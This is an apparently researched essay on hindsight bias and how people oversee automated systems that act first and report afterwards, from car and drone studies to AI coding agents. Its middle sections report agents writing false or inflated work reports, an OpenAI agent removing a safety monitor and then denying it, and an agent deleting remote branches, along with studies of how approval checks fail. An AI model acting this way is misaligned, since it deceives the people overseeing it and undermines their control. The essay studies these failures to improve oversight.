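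After each of the four drives, people rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.64. They trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it explained them afterwards (*p* = .018). That *p*-value means a gap at least this large would occur about 18 times in 1,000 if timing made no difference. People also trusted the car more when it explained beforehand than when it gave no explanation (*p* = .013) or asked for approval (*p* = .04). When Du and colleagues averaged trust across the drives with explanations before and after, it was not significantly higher than with no explanation (*p* = .482).

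When participants ranked the four drives by trust, they put the one in which the car explained itself before acting and the one in which it asked for approval above the other two (*p* < .001 for each comparison). The top two did not differ significantly (*p* = .308). Asking for approval therefore did better in the rankings than in the ratings. One reason it did not do even better may be that people considered the car that asked less intelligent than the car that explained itself and then acted (*p* = .041).

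The results for the other measures were weaker. People preferred getting an explanation before the car acted over getting no explanation (*p* = .013) and over being asked (*p* = .031). Du and colleagues conclude that people also preferred explanations before the action to explanations after it, but they report no significant difference between those two in their pairwise comparisons. Mental workload (*p* = .09) and anxiety (*p* = .666) did not differ significantly across the four drives.

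People who heard about an action afterwards trusted the car less than those who heard beforehand. If trust reduces scrutiny, they should have examined its decisions more, which goes against Van Rooy's argument. But the experiment measured neither scrutiny nor hindsight bias. The car always acted reasonably, so there were no bad decisions to find. Participants also knew they did not have to watch the road and could not take control.

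The events also differed between drives, which is another reason for caution. In the drive with explanations afterwards, the car changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly, while in the drive with explanations beforehand, it slowed down behind an oversized vehicle. The two drives that people ranked highest both included a police vehicle approaching from behind, and the two they ranked lowest both included one parked on the shoulder. Some of the difference in trust may therefore have come from the events rather than the timing of the explanations.

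Du and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Moritz Körber and others, in which a car prompted the driver to take over and gave the reason afterwards. The explanation did not significantly increase trust, but drivers felt they understood the system and its reasons better. That feeling may matter more for hindsight bias than trust does, because people can mistake the ease of explaining an event for an ability to predict it. The experiment did not test whether drivers made that mistake.

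### Consent and exception in the air

Research on aircraft and drones often compares management by consent with *management by exception*, in which the machine acts unless a person intervenes. Under management by exception, the machine may announce an action and give the person time to veto it, or it may act while the person monitors it and steps in if necessary. Only the second arrangement resembles an act-first system, so a result about management by exception may actually be about warnings.

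In a 2002 experiment by Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper, people supervised up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that people performed better and understood the situation better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception.

Accounts of the 2004 follow-up study conflict. Cummings and Mitchell write that it found no difference, while Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, writes that management by exception led to a higher workload and poorer performance. Reynolds compared the two arrangements again in a drone simulator, with pilots, air traffic controllers and people from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), and found no significant difference in performance, workload or situation awareness.

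Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. They assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself but gave the person up to 30 seconds to veto each action. The person occasionally received a chat message that a target was no longer on the list and had to make sure no drone attacked it.

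Across all levels, people let the drones destroy eight wrong targets, seven of them when the workload was high. Those with the veto system destroyed more wrong targets than those at the two middle levels, which Cummings and Mitchell take as a sign of complacency. But the difference was not significant, and people who fired the weapons manually also made more of these errors than the middle groups, which complacency about automatic firing cannot explain. With only three people per group, one careless participant could produce the whole pattern.

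The same experiment also suggests that more human involvement is not always better. Under high workload, the worst overall performance came from people whose computer warned them of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but left them to make the changes. They asked for too many delays, which added to their own workload.

It is also hard to know when to intervene on one's own initiative. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods presented controllers, pilots and dispatchers with incidents from a possible future system in which aircraft choose more of their own flight paths and the controller manages exceptions. Stepping in early was hard to justify because it would reduce the flow of traffic, and hard to carry out because of the workload. Stepping in late was just as difficult. When a system asks for approval, the person at least knows when to decide. After an action,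 the overseer must decide whether and when to intervene, and may need a stronger reason to undo something than to refuse it.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred being asked before automation acts (management by consent), mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them. But pilots can miss a great deal under the arrangement they prefer, as those in the 757 simulator did.

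### How less checking can look like better reliability

Even if acting first has only small effects on hindsight bias and scrutiny, the two effects could reinforce each other. Suppose an act-first system carries out 1,000 actions a month, of which 20 are faulty. Five of the faults are visible in the notice, and the overseer catches all five. The overseer finds each of the other 15 only if they happen to check that action in detail.

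If the overseer checks a random share *p* of the actions, the average number of known faults is

known faults = 5 + 15*p*

Now suppose that the overseer gets busy and cuts the checks from 20% of actions to 5%:

| | Checks on 20% | Checks on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Faults visible in the notice | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden faults found | 3 | 0.75 |
| Known faults | 8 | 5.75 |
| Hidden faults not found | 12 | 14.25 |
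| Apparent fault rate | 0.8% | About 0.6% |
| True fault rate | 2% | 2% |

The number of known faults falls from eight to about six, so the system seems to have improved by more than a quarter even though it hasn't changed. An overseer who mistakes this drop for a real improvement may trust the system more and reduce the checks again.

Hindsight bias could make the lower rate of checking seem sensible. Once the overseer has found a hidden fault, its signs look obvious, so the overseer may conclude that this system's faults are easy to spot and that random checks add little. If an undiscovered fault later causes harm, it too may look like something the overseer would have noticed at a glance. If a hidden fault does no harm, the overseer counts the action as another success.

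The overseer can correct for the change by dividing the number of hidden faults found by the share of actions checked. Finding three faults a month when checking 20% of actions gives an estimate of 15, and so does finding an average of 0.75 a month when checking 5%. But the correction works only on average. In any given month, an overseer who checks 5% of actions has about a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of finding none of the 15 hidden faults, and could then easily conclude that there were none. At 20%, the chance is about 4%.

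The decline has limits. The five visible faults keep occurring, so the apparent rate cannot fall below 0.5%. A serious failure may also lead people to start checking again, as the aid's early mistake did for students in the simulated space capsule.

Systems that ask first can produce the same illusion of reliability. A guard who approves every request without reading it will also miss the hidden faults. But he has to press a button each time, which gives him at least a brief chance to look.

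### The missing experiment

A limited search found no studies that measured hindsight bias at different levels of automation. The closest was the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, who measured changes in trust but discuss hindsight bias as one of several biases that might affect people's reactions to automation.

An experiment to fill this gap would have to vary the timing and keep everything else the same. Participants could oversee a simulated building in one of four groups:

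| Group | First message | Is the result known yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | Before the action, which waits for approval | No |
| Warned | Before the action, which goes ahead unless vetoed | No |
| Informed early | Just after the action | No |
| Informed late | After the action, together with the result | Yes |

The first four groups would eventually learn the results and then estimate how likely each one had been before the system acted. A fifth group would make foresight estimates for the same cases without ever learning the results. Subtracting these from the other groups' estimates would give each group's hindsight bias.

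Comparing the warned group with the group informed early would show whether it matters that the system acts first. Comparing the two informed groups would show whether it matters that the result arrives with the notice. If only the group informed late had more hindsight bias, designers could keep systems that act first and send the notices sooner. The researchers could also test the role of forecasts by asking a random half of each group to predict the results before beginning.

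To measure scrutiny, the researchers could record which of the necessary readings people opened, as Manzey and colleagues did, and then ask them what those readings showed. Some of the system's decisions would need to be faulty, and the faulty ones should turn out well as often as the sound ones, so that participants couldn't find the faults just by looking at the results.

The groups would also need the same wording and the same time to read each message, and refusing an action would have to take as much effort as reversing it. In the 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, people with a veto had a fixed period to check, which may be why they checked more. People in the asked and warned groups would also prevent some actions and so never see their results. The researchers could address this by telling everyone that the system in an identical building had carried out every action, and reporting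 what happened there.

Such an experiment would have to be large. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups takes about 16/*d*² people in each. Salmen and colleagues found a hindsight bias of 0.36 when they compared separate groups of people, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 123 people per group. But this experiment would have to detect a change in the bias, which is likely to be smaller than the bias itself. If timing changed the bias by half its size, or 0.18, each group would need about 494 people.

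## What happens when AI agents report on work they have already done?

AI agents that write software used to ask before each step, but now they often report only after taking many. The best-documented case is Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, then reports what it did. By default, it used to ask for approval before every edit and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this prevented people from starting a large task and walking away.

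Many Claude Code users stopped approving the agent's actions manually before Anthropic dropped manual approval as the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had a standing rule that let the agent run almost any command without asking.

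In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode a second AI model checks the riskier actions before they happen, but the user mostly hears about them afterwards, so for the user the system acts first. The code editor Cursor has a similar mode, which interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

People who stop approving each action may still supervise. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many faults people let through.

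### Approval fatigue

Asking first gives people a chance to stop an action, but they may not use it. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention when they have to approve many actions in a row. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for creating auto mode and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, they accepted 97%.

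A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If one action in a hundred is faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may have reviewed the plans more carefully, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

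The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Part of the decline may also have occurred because testers who read each prompt worked more slowly and were less likely to reach the later ones. Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical. In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes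 infrastructure.

People who carefully review one part of an agent's work can still neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked separately about the finished code and the actions the agent took to produce it, because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different.

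Hearing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. All of these figures come from developers' own descriptions of their habits.

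### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people lose more than their attention during a long session. In their view, people who use agents for a long time gradually lose the ability to oversee them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and the user has to judge them while trying to get their own work done.
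2. Users cope by skimming, approving, and leaving the hard thinking to the agent.
3. The skills they stop practising decline, including the knowledge they would need to spot an error or take over.
4. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train later models. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

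In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called the third step an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments support the claim that people rely too much on machines and check too little. For the loss of ability, Mitchell and colleagues cite an EEG study of brain activity that found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The study used measurements rather than self-reports, but it concerns essay writing, and weaker connectivity during a task does not show that anyone has lost a skill. The evidence about overseeing agents comes mostly from interviews and developers' accounts, such as one complaint that approving an agent's steps makes "the loop stultifying". Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a potential feedback loop and give no data showing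 that it occurs.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and others in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task, but the people understood the code less well. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. Someone who does not understand a program is poorly placed to review changes to it. But these people lacked knowledge of one program, and their general ability may not have declined. In the space capsule study, students who used the most automated aid lost a little manual skill but not their ability to diagnose faults, which matters more to an overseer.

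Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt somewhat, but it doesn't show that they adapt enough.

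Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because a person has to read an explanation critically to benefit from it, and explanations can also increase misplaced trust. They also reject the idea that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. Nobody has demonstrated such reliable agents, they argue, and users tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers, which makes their preferences a poor guide for training.

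Their remedies include regular breaks, moving people between tasks, and making sure that whoever checks the work does not benefit from approving it. They also suggest planting errors to test overseers and asking them questions at high-stakes moments.

### How developers review finished work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing its output afterwards, and although one of them read and approved every line, others used shortcuts:

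- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Reviewing someone else's code is slow, and one developer compared it to reading another person's handwriting. If the agent fixes a mistake, it may also change other parts of the program, so the developer has to review everything again. The developers in this study mostly delegated small tasks, and larger ones would presumably be harder to check.

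People also have much more to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes another study in which one participant's weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, but only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

A better display may not be enough to help people catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work afterwards. They missed errors when the display listed and summarised the agent's steps. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

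*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should give up most of this checking because agents can already meet every aim of code review faster. It says that mandatory human review of routine changes is hard to defend, and that people should concentrate on matters such as security and long-lasting design decisions. But someone still has to decide which changes are routine, and it is risky to base that decision on the agent's own account.

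### When the system writes its own notice

The same model that did an agent's work also writes the message about it, whereas a door timer's message comes from a template that a person wrote in advance. Suppose a developer's agent reports, "The login test failed because the settings file pointed to an old database. I corrected the path, and everything now works." Those two sentences give the developer a cause, an action, a result and a verdict on the result.

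When an agent reports on a failure it has already dealt with, its message gives the developer a ready-made explanation. This can make the result look inevitable, and fluent wording may make the problem seem easy to foresee. The developer never has to work out what else could have caused the failure, so little prompts them to question the explanation. This is an inference, not a finding about agents.

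The verdict in an agent's report may also be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Some of the claims that went beyond the evidence may still have been true, so the share of reports containing a false claim may be lower than 37%.

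In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated how well the task had gone. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a program that could not find its database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table. Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

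Fischhoff's students judged an outcome more likely when they were told it had happened, even if it had not. In the same way, a developer who believes a false report of success could come to feel that the repair was bound to work. Hindsight bias would then make the failure harder to suspect.

Reports also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions from the same public collection that Yang and colleagues used. An agent's final message referred to about one in eleven of its actions. When a language model was given only that message and asked to reconstruct the types of action, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Some omissions are harmless, since nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened, and the last message of a long session may cover only the last request. However, reports were no more complete in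 the sessions that later needed human correction, so a brief report doesn't show that the work went smoothly.

The same study compared the reports with the plans that agents had stated beforehand. Reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the actions, but they shifted towards the plan as the actions departed from it. This undermines the first of the developers' shortcuts, because someone who checks the report against the plan may find that they agree even when the agent did something else.

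Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also hoped to use a language model to measure how often claims were false. They dropped the measure after checking it by hand, because the model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader found unsupported by the log.

AI agents have also given misleading reports in controlled tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

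*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor from a program it was migrating and then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October 2026. The company suggested that the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but said that it had no satisfying explanation yet. *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the incident happened during internal coding work and that OpenAI did not class it among its most severe. A user who had only the agent's message would have believed that the monitor was still in place, and would have needed a record that the agent had not written to find out otherwise.

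Auto mode's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Its designers remove the agent's own explanations so that the check evaluates "what the agent did, not what the agent said". A human overseer who reads only the final summary gets the agent's account of its work without the record of its actions.

One alternative is to design notices around decisions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether software can find the consequential choices in an agent's record that a user should verify, along with the evidence for each. In one example, an agent cleaning up at the end of a session deleted saved data that the user may have wanted to keep. Asking the user about the deletion gives them something specific to check, unlike a notice that reads "cleaned up the session".

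### Is it cheaper to ask first or act first?

Both arrangements let some faults through, so the choice between them depends on how many faults people miss and what the delay costs. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Share of the agent's actions that are faulty |
| *H* | Harm from a faulty action if nobody stops or reverses it |
| *m* | Share of faults that the overseer misses when asked for approval |
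| *d* | Cost of the delay each time the agent asks |
| *r* | Share of faults that the overseer catches after the action |
| *u* | Share of the harm that the overseer can undo after catching a fault |

Suppose that reviewing an action takes the same effort before or after it, and that the overseer reviews it only once. If the agent asks first, each action costs the delay plus the harm from the faults the overseer misses:

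cost of asking first = *d* + *pmH*

If the agent acts first there is no delay, but every fault does its full harm except for the part that somebody catches and undoes:

cost of acting first = *pH*(1 − *ru*)

Acting first is therefore cheaper when

*d* > *pH*(1 − *ru* − *m*)

Say that 1% of actions are faulty and each fault does $1,000 of harm, so that the average action carries $10 of possible harm. The right-hand side is then the threshold that the cost of delay has to exceed:

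| Situation | *m* | *r* | *u* | Act first if a delay costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful overseer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $3.00 |
| Complacency reduces later checks | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $6.20 |
| Nobody can undo the harm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | $7.00 |
| Careless approval | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Nothing (−$2.60) |
| Careless approval and few later checks | 0.86 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $0.60 |
| Careless approval, and nobody can undo the harm | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0 | $1.40 |

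Complacency about notices roughly doubles the threshold, from $3.00 to $6.20, so an arrangement that made sense with an attentive overseer may stop making sense as the overseer comes to trust the agent. Careless approval lowers the threshold. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. An overseer with that approval rate prevents only 14% of the harm by reviewing actions beforehand, while one who catches half the faults afterwards and undoes 80% of the damage they caused prevents 40%.

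Comparing a careless approver with a careful reader of notices would be unfair, though, since they may be the same person. The assumption that people catch half the faults afterwards is also a little optimistic. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers testing a coding agent fixed 39% of its silent defects, even though they were required to check its work. If people approve carelessly and check little afterwards, acting first is better even when waiting for approval would cause a delay costing only 60 cents, mainly because neither kind of review achieves much.

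The negative threshold also depends on nobody reviewing an action again after approving it. If the overseer reviews it a second time and catches the remaining faults at the same rate *r*, the threshold becomes *pH*(1 − *ru*)(1 − *m*), or $4.20 for the fairly careful overseer and about 80 cents for the careless approver. It cannot be negative, because an approval step can then only reduce harm, though the second review also takes time.

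Thresholds rise in proportion to the harm. If a fault does $100,000 of damage instead of $1,000, the first threshold is $300, more than most interruptions of a programmer would cost. An automatic check that stops 89% of faulty actions before they happen lowers the first threshold from $3.00 to 33 cents. But the remaining faults may be harder to spot, so people might miss a larger share of them.

### Undoing what an agent has done

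Most agent actions seem to be reversible. In a sample of almost a million actions, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, though, an agent that takes 500 actions would take four irreversible ones on average. An AI model did the classifying, and it judged each action from limited context.

In one incident recorded in Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer.

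Some systems prepare for mistakes. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which creates a compensating action for each step of a job and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a list of executed actions so that a separate agent can reverse them. Compensating actions do not always restore the original situation. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

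*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback, the ability to undo changes, is the rarest capability among the systems it covers. Reversing a payment or a deletion outside the system is even less commonly supported than correcting a false entry in the agent's memory. The survey also found that most systems do not record which information led to which actions. In those systems, an overseer who discovers a false memory entry has no list of decisions to repair.

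Researchers disagree about how well anyone can know in advance whether an action is reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the work begins. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also classify actions in advance, using five levels. But in experiments with files and databases, they found that recovery depends partly on what the system saved beforehand and what changed afterwards. An overseer may be able to restore an overwritten file within a minute, but may find it harder once three colleagues have edited the new version.

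In the cost model, this means that *u* falls while a fault goes unnoticed. With late notices and complacency, the overseer therefore catches fewer faults and can repair less of the harm from each. An undo button could also encourage complacency. If it raises *u* from 0.8 to 0.95, but the overseer relaxes and *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of harm that the overseer prevents drops from 40% to 38%.

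Because *r* does not matter when nobody can undo the harm, it makes sense to let agents take reversible steps without asking and to have them ask before taking any others. Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Asking only about irreversible actions would avoid much of that friction. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard of this kind on recorded runs. It stopped for approval in all 29 runs where an attack had led to a harmful action, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data stopped in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine requests for approval.

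An overseer who gets few requests has less reason to tire of them, but each one matters more. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts before it.

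## Can a review after the event correct for hindsight?

If people approve an agent's actions carelessly and skim its reports, a later review may be the first time anyone thinks hard about a decision. Van Rooy proposes such a review, *post-decision analysis*, as a remedy for hindsight bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also lists post-decision audits among the stages where human judgement can enter automated decision-making, but warns against assuming that adding a person is enough.

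The review is supposed to compare the result with what people expected, but an overseer who hears about an action afterwards has usually recorded no expectation. The reviewers have to find one elsewhere and stop the result from influencing their opinion of the decision.

### What a review involves

The idea implies roughly five steps, though Van Rooy does not set out a procedure. Suppose reviewers are investigating the night the east door locked on a visitor.

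1. They collect what the system and the guard could have known at 22:00, such as the timer's settings, the badge records and the camera images, and leave out everything that came later.
2. They find out what anyone expected, for example how likely it seemed that somebody was still inside.
3. They compare the expectation with the result. If they expected the timer to trap someone once in 200 nights, one bad night does not show that the estimate was wrong.
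4. They judge whether it was sensible to lock the door on the information available at 22:00, whatever happened next.
5. They change a rule or a limit if the decision was bad or if they have learned something about the odds. For example, the timer might wait while the badge records show somebody in the building.

Judging a decision separately from its result is hard, even for people who discuss only the decision. For *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues gave six written cases to 62 doctors who supervise trainees in general practice. In every case the trainee overlooked a second possible diagnosis. One trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung.

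The supervisors gave the trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered despite the missed diagnosis, and 5.25 when the patient got worse because of it. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the worse outcome changed the average score from a pass to a fail. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's reasoning rather than the outcome. Scoring the case again after writing the comments made no significant difference. Reviewers would therefore do better to write down their judgement of a decision before they learn how it turned out.

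Reviewers also need a standard for judging a decision. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a flight simulation in which one fuel tank held too little fuel and its gauge did not work. Crews who managed their fuel in the standard way lost an engine later in the flight. One flight engineer, worried about the broken gauge, drew on the tanks in a non-standard way and avoided the problem. He made an error according to the rulebook but got a better result than everyone else. The same choice might have looked reckless if he had mishandled the unfamiliar arrangement.

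Woods and colleagues doubt that any single standard is enough, and ask reviewers to state which one they are using. Stating the standard is fairly easy for a door timer, which either followed its settings or did not, but harder for an AI agent that had many acceptable ways to do a job.

### Where an expectation can come from

Asking the guard the next morning what he would have expected is not much use, because he already knows about the visitor. Better substitutes are a forecast that the system logs before it acts, an expectation that people write down for a whole class of actions, and an estimate from reviewers who have not seen the result.

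A simple timer makes no forecasts, but software that learned from years of badge records could attach a probability to each action. An AI agent could do the same before it changes a program, for example by recording a 70% chance that all the tests will pass. The agent must not be able to edit this record, because agents often overstate how well their work went when they report on it.

Comparing a machine's logged forecast with the result tests the machine's forecasting, but it cannot show what the overseer would have expected. The forecast does give the overseer a fixed number to set against the feeling that anyone could have seen the problem coming, though that number is of little help if the machine forecasts badly.

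People can write down their own expectations without considering every action. In January the guard might estimate that the timer will trap two people that year. The estimate helps him interpret the year as a whole, though not a particular night in March. If two is the right average and the incidents are independent, three or more will occur by chance in about 32% of years, and five or more in about 5%. He could decide in January to have the timer replaced after a fifth incident, so that he doesn't have to decide after each one whether there have been too many.

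### Scoring a 70% forecast

Suppose the door system sends its notice in two parts. The first part reads: "East door locked at 22:00. Closing time, no movement for 20 minutes. Chance that nobody will need the door before 06:00: 70%." The guard reads this in the morning, writes down whether he would have locked the door at those odds, and only then opens the second part, which gives the result.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

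score = (forecast − result)²

The result counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

| What happened | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needed the door | (0.7 − 1)² | 0.09 |
| Somebody needed the door | (0.7 − 0)² | 0.49 |

A single score of 0.49 is no reason to distrust the system, even though it is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets every time by always saying 50%. A correct 70% forecast scores 0.49 whenever the event doesn't happen, which is on average three nights in ten.

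A single good score can be just as misleading. Imagine a rival system that gives a 95% chance on the same nights, when the true chance is 70%. On a quiet night the rival scores 0.0025, much better than 0.09. Its overconfidence becomes visible only when somebody averages over many nights:

70% forecast: (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21

95% forecast: (0.7 × 0.0025) + (0.3 × 0.9025) ≈ 0.27

The overconfident system has a 70% chance of looking better after one night, about 15% after ten nights, and about 2% after 50.

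The score is less useful for rare disasters. If something goes wrong on 1% of nights, a system that always gives a 1% chance will average 0.0099, and a system that always gives 0% will average 0.0100, so it would take a very large number of nights to tell them apart. The guard would learn more by scoring forecasts of something more common, such as people still being in the building at closing time.

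A good forecast can also lead to a bad decision. If there is a 30% risk that somebody will need the door, locking it may be reasonable when they can ring a bell for help, but not when there is no other way out. So the guard should write down his opinion of the decision as well as read the forecast.

### Hiding the result from reviewers

A reviewer who does not know the result can estimate how likely it was beforehand and judge the decision without being influenced by what happened. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) show how much difference this can make in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They sent four written cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly in emergency medicine. For each case, they randomly told each doctor that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the result. The cases came from an earlier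 American study, whose researchers had designed them to range from excellent to poor care.

This is the share of doctors who considered the care adequate:

| Case | Bad result | No result given | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

For the remaining case, a headache with excellent care, the result made no significant difference.

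Doctors who did not know the result were the best at telling good care from poor, approving of the good care 76 percentage points more often. The gap was 64 points among doctors who read about good results and 39 among those who read about bad ones. A bad result mainly made good care look worse, and a good result made poor care look better.

Plaum and colleagues also asked doctors how likely a bad outcome had been. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who did not know the outcome put the chance at 14.9% on average, while those who had read that it was bad put it at 32.4%. In a real review, the average estimate from doctors who do not know the outcome could be used in place of a forecast if nobody made one before the event.

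Woods and colleagues recommend a similar method for accident investigations, which they call *neutral observer criteria*. Investigators ask people who do the same job how they would interpret the situation at successive points and what they would do, while trying to keep them from learning the outcome. The answers show whether the person under investigation did something unusual or what many colleagues would have done.

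Past incidents can also help a review correct for hindsight. A *mode error* probably contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. In a mode error, a pilot gives an instruction that would be right in one autopilot mode while the autopilot is in another. After the crash, people in the industry pointed to earlier flights on which other crews had made similar mistakes without crashing. Woods and colleagues see this as a sign of a weakness in the design, not just a lapse by one crew.

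Hiding the result works better than telling reviewers to disregard it. According to Woods and colleagues, warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to protect them. Persuading them that the reported result is false can help, but this is hardly practical in an investigation. Woods and colleagues report more success with getting people to consider how other results could have happened.

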